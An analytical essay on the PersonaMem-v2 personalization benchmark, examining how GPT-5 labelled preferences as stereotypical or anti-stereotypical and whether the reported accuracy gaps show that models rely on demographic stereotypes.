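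Published research is easier to trace, but it can mix beliefs with facts. Neplenbroek and colleagues accepted an item if an article described it as either a stereotype of the group or an actual preference of the group. The distinction matters little for their question, because a model could infer the user's group from either. It matters more in a test of over-reliance, where the right weight for a prior depends on its accuracy. WinoBias bases its stereotypes on labour statistics, which anyone can check, but they describe what people do and don't show what others believe. There are also no comparable statistics for most hobbies.

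The stereotypes in StereoSet, which crowd workers supplied, come closer to the definition because the workers can report what they have heard people say. Jha and colleagues object that such datasets treat each association as either a stereotype or not one, although stereotypes vary from place to place. They also object that the datasets' creators miss stereotypes they don't know about.

The SeeGULL dataset combines language models with local annotators. Three models were shown two known stereotypes at a time, each a pair such as a nationality and an adjective, and were asked for more, which produced 80,977 candidates. SeeGULL ranks these by a salience score, which is high when the models often attach an attribute to one country and seldom to others in its region. Three people living in the region then judged whether each of the top candidates was a commonly held opinion, whether or not they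 agreed with it.

For 7,750 of the associations, at least one annotator recognised a stereotype, but all three did so for only 15% of these (1,171). Developers who used this method to build a preference benchmark would have to decide how much agreement to require, and a strict rule could remove most of the stereotypical cases.

### Whose culture sets the stereotype?

Jha and colleagues also asked annotators in North America about the same groups, and their answers differed from those of local annotators. All three North American annotators recognised "scammers" as a stereotype of Nigerians, compared with two of the three local annotators. Two of the three North American annotators recognised "violent" as a stereotype of the Irish, as did all three local annotators. Regional differences also matter for researchers who adapt BBQ, because Parrish and colleagues chose biases relevant in the United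 States. *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German version for gender bias, lists earlier benchmarks for Dutch, Turkish, Spanish, Basque, Chinese, Korean and Japanese.

PersonaMem-v2 covers many nationalities, but many of its personas are North American. Feng and colleagues sorted their filtered pool of 685 personas by region and found 434 from North America (63%), nine from East Asia and three from Latin America. The full set may be less lopsided, because one filter removed personas whose short descriptions contained Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew characters. But even if every persona outside the pool came from elsewhere, North Americans would make up 43% of the 999 personas they started with. For KnowAct, they reduced the imbalance by taking at least two personas from each of 11 regions, which left 20 North Americans among the 50.

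Even when personas come from many countries, the labels may reflect either an outsider's or a local's view of those countries. To a foreigner, a taste for kaiseki, an expensive formal meal, seems typically Japanese. Within Japan, where most people share that nationality, the same taste may be a stronger sign of income or age. A Japanese annotator might therefore label it anti-stereotypical for a 20-year-old student in Osaka.

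Asking local people need not be expensive. KnowAct has 738 stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and neutral preferences. Jha and colleagues paid an average of 50 cents per association. Even if that bought only one rating, having three people rate each preference would cost about $1,100 at the same rate. The actual cost would probably be somewhat higher, because judging a preference against a whole persona takes longer than judging an adjective against a nationality.

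## Checking a preference by inferring the persona back from it

PersonaMem-v2 relies on GPT-5 to judge which preferences are stereotypical and which are anti-stereotypical. Jiang and colleagues describe one test of that judgement, the persona inference check, in which GPT-5 sees a preference without the persona and infers who is most likely to hold it. The inferred person should resemble the original persona if the preference is stereotypical and be very different if it is anti-stereotypical.

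### How the check works

GPT-5 first writes a preference for a persona. The pipeline then gives GPT-5 only the preference, and GPT-5 names the most likely persona. A stereotypical preference passes if this guess is close to the real persona, and an anti-stereotypical preference passes if the guess goes against it. At each filtering stage, Jiang and colleagues combine several votes from LLM judges (language models that grade a model's output).

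The table shows how this check might work for three real preferences from the dataset, which Feng and colleagues reproduce. The personas and guesses are made up as examples.

| Preference | Illustrative persona | Illustrative guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys kaiseki (stereotypical) | Japanese pharmacist, a woman of 61 | Affluent Japanese woman over 50 | Close, so it passes |
| Likes virtual-reality games (anti-stereotypical) | Retired seamstress in Ohio, aged 76 | Man in his twenties who works with computers | Opposed, so it passes |
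| Values quiet mornings with tea (neutral) | Electrician in Toronto, a man of 45 | – | No check |

The check can catch bad labels. A model asked for stereotypes will sometimes write something that is only plausible, such as "enjoys long dinners with friends" for the pharmacist. Nothing in that preference suggests a 61-year-old Japanese woman, so GPT-5 would probably guess someone else and the preference would fail. If GPT-5 wrote "likes quilting" as an anti-stereotypical preference for the seamstress, it would probably guess an older woman when checking, and that preference would also fail.

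### What the description leaves out

Jiang and colleagues describe the check in two sentences and don't define "close" or "against". A guess can match some of a persona's attributes and miss others. If one match were enough, a guess could pass by getting only the gender right, which would happen by luck about half the time. If every attribute had to match, almost nothing would pass, because a preference for a meal, for example, doesn't reveal that someone is a pharmacist. A preference that fits one of the persona's groups and defies another, as Derek Park's knitting does, could pass as either stereotypical or anti-stereotypical.

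The paper also doesn't report how many preferences fail the check. Its survival rate of around 30% is for question-answer pairs, which go through different filters. Either a very high or a very low pass rate would be a concern. If 95% of preferences passed, the check would have changed the data very little. If only 20% passed, the remaining preferences would be those that point most strongly to one kind of person, and results based on them might exaggerate the role of stereotypes in ordinary tastes.

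Jiang and colleagues report no human check of the guesses or the labels. The persona inference check skips neutral preferences. Testing those would need a different design, because a model that has to name the most likely persona will always name one, even when the preference is neutral. One option is to collect many guesses without the preference and many with it, then see whether adding the preference shifts the guesses towards some group.

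### From the preference to the group, and back

The check estimates how probable the group is given the preference. An assistant that guesses from demographics instead needs the probability of the preference given the group, which can be very different.

Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 100 people belong to a group and 8 of them like X, while only 9 of the other 900 people do. The group then accounts for 8 of the 17 people who like X, or 47%. If the other 900 people form nine groups of 100, each with one person who likes X, each of those groups accounts for only about 6%. The first group is therefore easily the best guess for someone who likes X, and X should pass as a stereotypical preference. But an assistant that assumed everyone in the group likes X would be wrong about 92 of its 100 members.

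Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(group | X) = P(X | group) × P(group) / P(X) = 8% × 10% / 1.7% = 47%

The size of the group affects only one of them. If the group were 1% of the population and the other rates stayed the same, only 7% of people with preference X would belong to it (8 out of 107). X would be harder to recognise as a stereotype of the group, but an assistant would have just as much reason to suggest it to a member. A check that took account of real group sizes would therefore favour stereotypes about large groups. It isn't known whether GPT-5 takes them into account.

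Anti-stereotypical preferences have the opposite problem, since a preference can point to another group and still be common in the persona's own. If 60% of older women and 95% of students like video calls, and the two groups are the same size, a person from either group who likes video calls has a 61% chance of being a student. The preference could therefore pass as anti-stereotypical for a 76-year-old woman, even though most older women share it. A model could often get such items right just by guessing from the persona's age, which would raise its score on anti-stereotypical preferences and make the accuracy gap look smaller than it should.

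In a multiple-choice question, the best guess depends on how common X is relative to the other options. If 8% of the group likes X and 20% likes each of the three alternatives, a reader with accurate statistics and no other evidence would never choose X. A model that chose it would be giving too much weight to what is distinctive about the group. However, GPT-5 deliberately wrote X for members of this group, so X may be much more common among the group's personas than among its real members. Guessing from stereotypes could then work better on the benchmark than with real users. The check can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't measure how common a preference is within a group.

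### Distinctive traits and common traits

Psychologists have a measure for what the check picks up, the diagnostic ratio, which Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt proposed in 1978. It is the share of a group that has a trait divided by the share of all people who have it. For X it is 8% divided by 1.7%, or 4.7. Multiplying the ratio by the group's share of the population gives 47% again, so a perfectly informed guesser would in effect measure the diagnostic ratio, scaled by group size. The ratio also suggests a cleaner definition of the three kinds of preference, with stereotypical preferences well above 1, anti-stereotypical ones well below 1, and neutral ones close to 1.

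*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) builds an economic model on a similar ratio, which divides a trait's frequency in the group by its frequency in a comparison group. For X, the ratio is 8 when the comparison group is everyone else. In the model, traits with a high ratio come to mind first, so people give them too much weight when they picture the group. For example, people think of Floridians as old because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of over-65s, even though only about 17% of its residents are elderly and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. Similarly, people associate the Irish with red hair, though only 10% of them have it.

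Bordalo and colleagues point out that the higher this ratio is, the more confident someone who follows Bayes' rule can be that a person with the trait belongs to the group rather than the comparison group. The persona inference check works on the same principle, so it is a sensible way to test whether a preference is a stereotype in their sense. However, it is a poor test of whether an assistant would be right to act on the preference.

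Their account also implies that a group's stereotype depends on which other group it is compared with. In a laboratory experiment, they showed participants a group of everyday objects next to a second group. Changing only the second group shifted participants' beliefs about the first towards whatever now distinguished it. Jiang and colleagues mention no comparison group in their check, so GPT-5 presumably uses one of its own, which could affect whether it infers a nationality or an age from kaiseki. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies the ratio to the political stereotypes of language models, where the comparison group is explicit.

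When people call a trait typical of a group, they sometimes mean that it is common in the group rather than distinctive of it. Krueger, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes*, asked 184 American students to estimate what percentage of women and of men had each of 12 personality traits, and to rate how typical each trait was of one sex. When the question was only how typical a trait was of women, for example, the trait's perceived prevalence among women affected ratings more than twice as much as the perceived difference between the sexes. When the question was how typical it was of women compared with men, the two effects were equally strong.

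This seems to conflict with the account of Bordalo and colleagues, but both may be right. Krueger and colleagues used the students' own estimates of how common each trait was. If distinctive traits had already inflated those estimates, ratings based on them would be exaggerated too.

When the groups being compared are similar in size, such as men and women, it is also easy to confuse the probability that a group member has a trait with the probability that someone with the trait belongs to the group. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have a trait, about 60% of the people with the trait belong to the first group, so the two probabilities are about the same. They are likely to differ widely in PersonaMem-v2, which has personas from many nationalities and occupations, most of them small groups, and whose preferences can be as rare as a taste for kaiseki.

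### One model as writer and checker

GPT-5 writes the preferences, infers the personas from them and supplies the votes. If it wrongly associates Glaswegian bus drivers with darts, it may give a bus driver that preference and later infer a bus driver from it. The preference would then pass because GPT-5 is consistent, even if nobody else makes the association. Jiang and colleagues also include GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano among the six models they test, and use three copies of GPT-5-Chat to grade the open-ended answers.

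Voting among copies of one model doesn't solve this, because the copies share most of their associations and tend to make the same mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time if their errors are independent.

Studies of other tasks have found that models do gain from writing their own tests. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate one another's texts into English and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first. When a model only wrote the texts and an independent program graded the translations, the model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own tests than on the other models' tests. When it also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.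 *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated themselves.

These effects may be smaller in other settings, because Xu and colleagues chose languages with little training data, where each model relied on a narrow range of phrases. They expect much weaker effects in languages such as English. Sharing GPT-5's stereotypes would also affect an accuracy gap differently, because it should make a model better on stereotypical preferences and worse on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap would then widen, but the overall score might barely change.

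In the earlier example, the model picked up the preference in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest. Its guesses were right 60% of the time for stereotypical preferences and 10% of the time for anti-stereotypical ones, which produced a gap of 35 points. A second model might rely on stereotypes just as heavily but share GPT-5's stereotypes on only half of the items. If its guesses on the other half are no better than chance among four options, it scores about 60% on stereotypical preferences and 42% on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of about 18 points. Comparing the two gaps would wrongly suggest that the second model stereotypes half as much.

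There is still a good case for using GPT-5, because a model can only fall back on associations it has. A list of stereotypes from a survey of people might include many that no current model has learned, and a model would show no gap on those items even if it tended to stereotype its users. GPT-5's own associations are therefore arguably the right material for testing GPT-5.

The defence works best for GPT-5 and closely related models. It doesn't show that the preferences are stereotypes in the ordinary sense, which requires the associations to be commonly held, and it doesn't justify comparing model families by their gaps. It also assumes that the associations run in both directions. A model may infer Japan from kaiseki almost every time, yet predict sushi or baseball when given a Japanese user. Measuring each model's prior from the persona alone, without any conversation, would show whether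 this happens and would need no new data.

### Other models, human raters and surveys

The simplest way to reduce the circularity is to have another company's model infer the persona. A preference would then pass only if two model families made the same association, which would filter out associations peculiar to GPT-5 but not stereotypes that both families had learned from similar text. Xu and colleagues have the same problem with their reference standard, the average ranking by the other models, and they acknowledge that those models may have biases too.

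Agreement between several judges can look more convincing than it is. *PersonaHate* (2026), a dataset for research on hate speech, takes its labels from six automated judges. The labels agreed with the majority of human raters at a kappa of 0.727, while pairs of human raters agreed with each other at only 0.411. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) A majority is less erratic than any single rater and so easier to agree with, which means the higher figure doesn't show that the judges were better than people. The human raters also checked the personas for stereotyping and flagged 3.2% of them, so it is practical to ask people this kind of question about generated personas.

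Human raters are best suited to labelling stereotypical preferences, because the definition depends on what people commonly associate with a group. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models leave a user's preference out of a reply when they should, uses human annotators because model labels were inconsistent in context-dependent cases. Three annotators judged each case, and only unanimous cases stayed in the dataset. Requiring unanimity would also make stereotype labels more reliable, but the SeeGULL ratings suggest it could remove most of the cases.

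The findings of Krueger and colleagues suggest that raters should answer two questions. The first, "Who is most likely to enjoy this?", repeats the persona inference check with people. The second, "Out of 100 people like this, how many would enjoy it?", gives their estimate of how common the preference is in the group, which is the probability an assistant needs. A benchmark with both answers could separate preferences that are distinctive and common from those that are distinctive but rare, like X. The estimates would still be beliefs, which may be exaggerated. Bordalo and colleagues report that researchers have found exaggeration more consistently in stereotypes about age and politics than in those about race and gender.

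Only data on real people can show how common a preference is, but surveys include few people who match a specific persona. A survey of 2,000 people would include about 200 members of the group in the example, 16 of whom would like X. The margin of error on the 8% would be almost 4 percentage points either way. If a persona had three unrelated attributes, each shared by a tenth of the population, about two people in the survey would match it. Surveys could therefore check broad claims about age or sex, but not claims about groups as narrow as retired Glaswegian bus drivers.

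Records of behaviour are larger but may lack the necessary demographics. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, draw on more than a million social media interactions and keep a preference only when many of a user's actions support it. The records contain no demographic information, so the pipeline samples each user's race, gender and sexual orientation, and GPT-5.5 invents a name, career and education that fit the preferences. The preferences are based on behaviour, but a link between a career and a taste may only reflect GPT-5.5's own associations. When a model judges whether a preference fits a deeper motive, they mix in decoys to detect a judge that agrees too easily. The older persona inference check would benefit from a similar safeguard. Pairing GPT-5's guesses with the wrong personas, and counting how often the judge still called them close, would give that check an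 error rate.

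## Accuracy on the three kinds of preference in PersonaMem-v2

PersonaMem-v2 tests whether a model can work out a user's preference from a long chat history and apply it to a new request. Six OpenAI models did best on stereotypical preferences, worse on neutral ones and worst on anti-stereotypical ones. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on what is typical of a population. They are probably at least partly right, but the way they built and scored the questions allows other explanations.

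### From a preference to a scored question

PersonaMem-v2 first turns each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user wants help with something else. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, reproduces some of the preferences of one PersonaMem-v2 persona. The stereotypical ones include a love of jollof rice and suya, two West African dishes, and taking part in traditional Nigerian celebrations. One anti-stereotypical preference is watching Nordic noir detective series. In an invented example of such a conversation, this user asks the assistant to translate a message to a colleague that mentions in passing staying up late to finish a Danish crime drama.

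The pipeline joins a persona's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. A changed preference always appears after the one it replaces. A 128,000-token version adds conversations about debugging code and solving maths problems, which are unrelated to the user's preferences. Some conversations are meant to mislead the model, such as those with messages that someone else wrote. Others contain a phone number or home address that a responsible model should not use, or a request to forget a preference.

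The test question comes at the end of the history. The user in the example asks what to watch on a long flight, and the model chooses between four replies, which recommend a Swedish detective series, a Nollywood comedy, a nature documentary and a recent blockbuster. All four are reasonable, but only the first reflects what this user has revealed.

GPT-5 writes these questions and answers, and several GPT-5 votes decide whether each set passes four filters. A chatbot must not be able to answer correctly without the history. The correct option must reflect the user's real preference, and no wrong option may do so. The text must also read naturally, without leftovers such as "Sure, here is the answer." About 30% of the sets pass. The dataset has 5,000 sets for testing, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation, so the pipeline probably generated more than 80,000.

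In the open-ended version, the model writes its own reply. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the reply reflects the preference, and Jiang and colleagues combine the three verdicts. The two formats gave similar results. For example, GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on open-ended questions. But random guessing scores 25% on multiple choice, while nobody knows how often a generic reply would satisfy the judges. If a user values extended family traditions, holiday advice that mentions visiting relatives might satisfy them even if the model had not read the history.

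### The results by kind

Three of the six models belong to the GPT-5 family (the Chat, mini and nano versions). The other three are o4-mini and the full and mini versions of GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues pooled the results across all six models and both history lengths.

| Kind of preference | Accuracy | Points above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% (±5.7) | 23.9 |
| Neutral | 41.6% (±3.3) | 16.6 |
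| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0% (±5.0) | 8.0 |

The models' accuracy was 15.9 points higher on stereotypical preferences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and their margin above chance was three times as large. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "population priors rather than individual behavior". *EvoArena* (2026), a later benchmark that borrows the same kinds of preference, includes anti-stereotypical ones because they make demographic priors less reliable and so push a model to rely on the user's history.

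Jiang and colleagues don't explain what the ± figures mean, so it is unclear how firm the gap is. The figures are most likely standard deviations across the combinations of model and history length, in which case the gap is several times larger than the noise, even allowing for three of the models being closely related. If they are standard errors, the gap is only about twice its own standard error, and the neutral score can't be distinguished from either of the others. The same models answered all three kinds of question, so a gap for each model would show how reliable the difference is, but the breakdown covers only the pooled results.

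It is also unclear whether the breakdown combines multiple-choice and open-ended scores. If it does, 25% is too high a baseline, because random guessing scores low on open-ended questions. The comparisons with chance here assume that all the scores are multiple-choice.

Accuracy can fall to about 33% for reasons other than stereotypes. It was 32.9% in conversations about physical health and 35.4% on preferences that change over time. It was only 17.5% when models had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's own. This is below chance, which suggests that models often noticed another person's preference in the conversation, mistook it for the user's, and chose the reply that catered to it. Accuracy is reported separately for each factor, so these effects could overlap. If anti-stereotypical preferences changed more often than others, for example, part of the accuracy gap would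 come from difficulty with updated preferences.

The mix of personas limits what we can learn from the gap about particular stereotypes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that 74.4% of the 953 personas with complete 32,000-token histories were between 25 and 44 years old, so the gap is weak evidence of how models treat a 76-year-old. It is more likely to reflect stereotypes about nationality, occupation or gender, though nobody has published a breakdown by attribute.

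### Stereotyped guesses or unequal clues

The gap has more than one explanation, because the three accuracies can't determine both *r* and *g* in the earlier formula, accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*. Two very different sets of values for *r* and *g* fit the results, apart from rounding.

| | Stereotypical | Neutral | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If only the guesses differ** | | | |
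| Preferences picked up (*r*) | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Guesses that are right (*g*) | 34% | 25% | 14% |
| **If only the clues differ** | | | |
| Preferences picked up (*r*) | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| Guesses that are right (*g*) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the first case, which Jiang and colleagues have in mind, models extract preferences equally well from every kind of conversation and fill the gaps with stereotypes. In the second, stereotypes don't help the models at all, and the conversations reveal some kinds of preference better than others. Any mixture of the two is also possible.

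In the second case, the clues would have to differ greatly, since models would need to pick up stereotypical preferences three times as often as anti-stereotypical ones. One possible cause is the persona inference check, which selects preferences that point clearly to one sort of person. Such preferences may be easier to recognise in a conversation. But the check also applies to anti-stereotypical preferences and skips neutral ones, so if it were responsible, models should find anti-stereotypical preferences easier than neutral ones, and they found them harder. This favours Jiang and colleagues' explanation, although it doesn't rule out other differences between the conversations.

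### What the models knew about the user

A model can't rely on a demographic prior unless it knows or infers the user's group. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the six models saw the persona. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed "system-role persona messages" from the 32,000-token histories before running several memory systems on them. A system message is text that a model receives ahead of the conversation, usually from the developer. The histories they used therefore seem to have come with some description of the persona, which is indirect evidence that the six models might have seen it.

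If the six models were given such a message, the gap reflects how they respond to stated demographics, as in the first PersonaMem benchmark, and developers could reduce it by leaving demographic details out. (The message can't have listed the preferences too, or the models would surely have scored far higher.) If the models were given only the conversations, they had to infer the user's demographic group first, and a product without user profiles would have the same problem.

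The models would have had plenty of cues to a user's background. Bao and colleagues note that the persona's name can appear as a speaker label, but the other preferences in the history are probably a stronger cue. A user who mentions jollof rice in one conversation and a Nigerian holiday in another strongly suggests a background, and the model may then expect the user's other tastes to match it.

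Higher accuracy on stereotypical preferences than on anti-stereotypical ones may have a cause other than demographic bias. Suppose a model is given a history that mentions a user's jollof rice, drumming and dance workshops, and predicts that they also read classics of African literature, another of the persona's stereotypical preferences. The model may have inferred a nationality and applied a stereotype. It may equally have relied on the user's repeated choice of things from one culture, which is evidence about the individual and would be just as good if the user were Norwegian. Predicting from these choices would also produce a gap in accuracy, because stereotypical preferences support one another, while the rest of the history seems to contradict an anti-stereotypical one.

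This persona's anti-stereotypical preferences also support one another to some extent. They include Nordic noir, Scandinavian-inspired design, ambient music, quiet coffee shops and muted fabrics. It is hard to say how much the two patterns offset each other across 1,000 personas. A tester could find out by replacing all the stereotypical preferences in some histories with a statement of the user's nationality. Any gap that remained on the same test questions would have to come from the nationality.

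### How clear the clues were

PersonaMem-v2's conversations give only weak clues to users' preferences. Feng and colleagues asked four models direct questions about preferences that appeared only in the original conversations. GPT-4o-mini recalled 9% of them, and the best of the four, Gemini 3.1 Flash, recalled 56%. When the user stated the same preferences outright, those two models recalled 84% and over 99%. Even an ideal reader would have an accuracy gap with evidence this weak, so the 15.9-point gap does not by itself show that the models gave their priors too much weight.

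The examples in *SubtleMemory* give some reason to suspect that the clues are fainter for anti-stereotypical preferences. An email about cooking jollof rice is hard to misread. An email that suggests meeting in a quiet coffee shop might reveal a dislike of loud social events, or the two people might just want to talk. But the contrast is far from consistent. The anti-stereotypical preference for Nordic noir is as specific as the stereotypical one for jollof rice, and the stereotypical "values strong ties to extended family traditions" is as vague as anything on the anti-stereotypical list.

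The misleading conversations put other people's messages into a user's history, so a careful reader should sometimes doubt that a surprising taste belongs to the user. If a user with strongly Nigerian tastes pastes in a paragraph about Danish television, it is a little more likely that somebody else wrote it. An ideal reader would therefore pick up fewer anti-stereotypical preferences. A model that took this doubt too far would attribute every atypical remark to someone else. The pooled accuracy doesn't show whether a model's doubt is reasonable or biased in this way.

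Checking the clues would take fairly little work. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, each row of the benchmark contains the preference, its kind and the conversation excerpt that revealed it. A tester could show people only the excerpt, with names and other demographic details removed, and ask them to choose among the four options. If people did equally well on all three kinds of preference, unequal clues would no longer be a serious explanation for the gap.

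### Whether the wrong options match the stereotype

The wrong options matter because a model can only choose a stereotypical answer if one is offered. In the invented example, a model that guesses from nationality would pick the Nollywood comedy. If a cooking show replaced the comedy and the other options stayed the same, the model might still avoid the Swedish series as unlikely, but it would have no obvious favourite. It would then pick the right answer by chance more often, and the gap would be smaller.

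Jiang and colleagues require every option to be reasonable but don't say whether any should fit the stereotype of the user's group. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the wrong answers as plausible but either not personalised or "inappropriately personalized". An inappropriately personalised answer could fit the stereotype or use a preference the user has since dropped. The number of stereotypical wrong options could therefore vary a lot between questions.

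Sorting the models' wrong answers by whether they were stereotypical would give much more direct evidence of stereotyping than the accuracy gap does. On anti-stereotypical preferences, the models were wrong 67% of the time. If they had missed the clue and guessed at random, they would have chosen each of the three wrong options about 22% of the time. If they were guessing from demographics, they would have chosen a stereotypical option much more often than that wherever there was one. A faint clue alone would not make a model favour the Nollywood comedy over the nature documentary. The analysis would need only the existing answers and a label for each option.

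### What a run without the history would show

Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate the six models are without the conversations. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the long histories and the short ones. But the short histories still contain every relevant conversation, so this comparison measures whether the extra material distracts the models, not how often they could guess correctly.

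A useful experiment would have three conditions. In the first, the model gets only the question and the four options, which would show whether the answer can be guessed from the wording more often for one kind of preference. The second adds the persona's demographic details, so any change in accuracy would come from the model's stereotypes. The third adds the history, as in the published test.

The two sets of values in the table above imply different accuracies in the second condition, where the models see only the demographic details. If the models' guesses are responsible for the gap, accuracy should be around 34% for stereotypical preferences and 14% for anti-stereotypical ones. If the clues are responsible, it should be about 25% for both. The results might not match these figures exactly, because a full profile could trigger stronger stereotypes than the hints in a chat history do.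 Still, thousands of questions should be enough to distinguish a 20-point gap from no gap.

The first condition is also worth running because a model might score well below 25% without the history. The pipeline was meant to use GPT-5 to discard any question that a chatbot could answer without the history, so GPT-5 would probably not pick the right option on the remaining questions without it. The same might be true of a closely related model such as GPT-5-mini. If so, an accuracy of 33% would reflect more use of the conversation than it appears to.

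This filter could also have changed the gap. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5 was given the persona when it tried to answer the questions. If it was, the filter would have removed many of the stereotypical questions that can be answered from demographics alone, and the published gap would understate how much stereotypes help. If GPT-5 was given only the question, those items would have stayed in.

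### Training a small model on the same data

Jiang and colleagues also used the data to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters (the OpenAI models in the test are thought to be much larger). They began with 300 steps of supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The model made eight attempts at each question, and the training method, GRPO, made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average. Four fifths of the questions were multiple choice. The rest were open-ended, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat supplied the rewards for those. None of the personas used for training appeared in the test.

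In a second version, the model reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and revises a written memory of at most 2,048 tokens after each chunk. It then answers the question from the memory alone. Both versions beat GPT-5-Chat.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

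Jiang and colleagues don't break down the trained models' results by kind of preference, so it is unclear whether training narrowed the accuracy gap. Higher accuracy alone should narrow it a little. If training made the model better at picking up preferences, and its guesses were right as often as in the first half of the earlier table, an overall accuracy of 53.8% would mean that it picked up about 38% of preferences. The gap would still be 12 or 13 points.

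Training could also have made the model's guesses more stereotyped. Reinforcement learning rewards a right answer however the model arrived at it. A guess from demographics earns a reward when the preference is stereotypical but not when it is anti-stereotypical, so the effect depends on how common each kind is among the 18,000 training questions. Jiang and colleagues don't report those proportions either. GPT-5 wrote both the training and test questions, so the model could learn which tastes GPT-5 tends to give to a Nigerian or a nurse and use that to answer test questions, even though the personas are new.

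A weakness of the memory version is that the model must select what to record before it receives the user's question. If it omits the Danish crime drama as a stray detail, later reasoning can't recover it. However, the memory is ordinary text, so a researcher could count how many preferences of each kind the final version contains. That count would show whether atypical tastes disappear when the model summarises the user or only when it answers.

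### Later work on the benchmark

The accuracy figures for each kind of preference are for models from 2025. No one seems to have published the same figures for newer models, although several papers from 2026 use the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, but they used only the personas and conversations, and wrote new prompts to measure how readily models agree with a user who is wrong. Bao and colleagues used the original 5,000 multiple-choice questions, but they tested GPT-4.1-mini, one of the original six models, and reported results by type of conversation rather than by kind of preference.

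Jiang and colleagues concluded that models miss so many preferences mainly because of weak reasoning, since giving them a shorter history didn't help. Bao and colleagues kept the same model and changed only the system that stored the history and selected material from it. Accuracy ranged from 38.7% to 53.3% across seven systems, so it evidently also depends a great deal on the material the model is given when it answers. A better memory system might therefore narrow the accuracy gap even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same.

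## Whether models act on the preferences they remember

A model can answer wrongly on PersonaMem-v2 because it failed to identify the user's preference in the chat history, or because it identified the preference but recommended something else. In July 2026, Feng and colleagues separated these causes with KnowAct, which tests each preference once for recall and once for use.

Earlier results suggested that models can remember a preference without acting on it. On the first PersonaMem benchmark, Jiang and colleagues found that models were right 60–70% of the time when recalling facts and tracking changes, but only 30–50% of the time when fitting a reply to the user's latest situation. The two kinds of questions covered different preferences, though, so the scores can't show whether a model failed to apply something it knew.

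### A recall test and a behaviour test

KnowAct takes 20 preferences from each of 50 PersonaMem-v2 personas. Of these 1,000 preferences, 738 are stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral, and the other 262 concern health or therapy. The recall test asks about the preference directly, for example "Do I enjoy VR-based gaming experiences?" The behaviour test makes a request whose answer the preference should influence. For the virtual reality preference, the user has $600 to refresh a gaming set-up in a small flat and asks what to prioritise. GPT-5 wrote both tests and judges the answers. The tests run in separate sessions, so the recall question can't remind the model of the preference.

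The utilisation rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the model also acts on:

utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

A model that recalls 80 preferences and acts on 20 of them has a utilisation rate of 25%, regardless of how it performs on those it does not recall.

Each preference appears at three levels of expression. At the explicit level, the user states the preference, for example by saying that they enjoy virtual-reality games. The incidental level uses the original PersonaMem-v2 conversation, in which the user mentions a program for walking through a virtual reconstruction of an ancient temple. The inferential level uses a new conversation that is about the preference but never names it, as when the user complains of fogged lenses and of feeling sick when turning in a game set among ruins. The tests and the roughly 60 other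 conversations in the history stay the same at all three levels.

Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each read the whole history, roughly 30,000 tokens. The other 12 are memory systems that select or condense the history for GPT-4o-mini. BM25, the simplest, retrieves the ten conversations that share the most distinctive words with the request. Mem0 extracts short facts from each conversation and retrieves the relevant ones. Zep stores people, things and their relations in a graph with dates.

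### What the recall scores can show

Without any history, the models answered almost none of the recall questions correctly. Scores ranged from 0.4% for Claude to 2.7% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini did worst on anti-stereotypical preferences (1.2%) and best on therapy preferences (9%). Feng and colleagues conclude that anti-stereotypical preferences are almost impossible to guess and therefore the most reliable kind for diagnosis.

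That ranking depends on very few answers. GPT-4o-mini got 3 of the 252 anti-stereotypical questions right, compared with the 6 or so it would have got at its average rate for stereotypical, neutral and health preferences. Many questions have the answer "yes", so a model willing to guess would have got a large share of them right. The low scores therefore suggest that the models mostly declined to answer because they had no record of the user. They might be more willing to guess when they have a history that reveals the user's nationality or age. A better control would remove only the conversation that contains the preference and keep the other 60.

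With the full history, the systems recalled stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences at nearly equal rates at the explicit level. At the incidental level, all 16 systems recalled more of the stereotypical ones. Gemini recalled 69% of stereotypical preferences and 56% of anti-stereotypical ones, and Claude recalled 58% and 50%. At the inferential level, the gap narrowed to 4 points for Gemini and 1 point for Claude, while GPT-4o recalled slightly more of the anti-stereotypical preferences.

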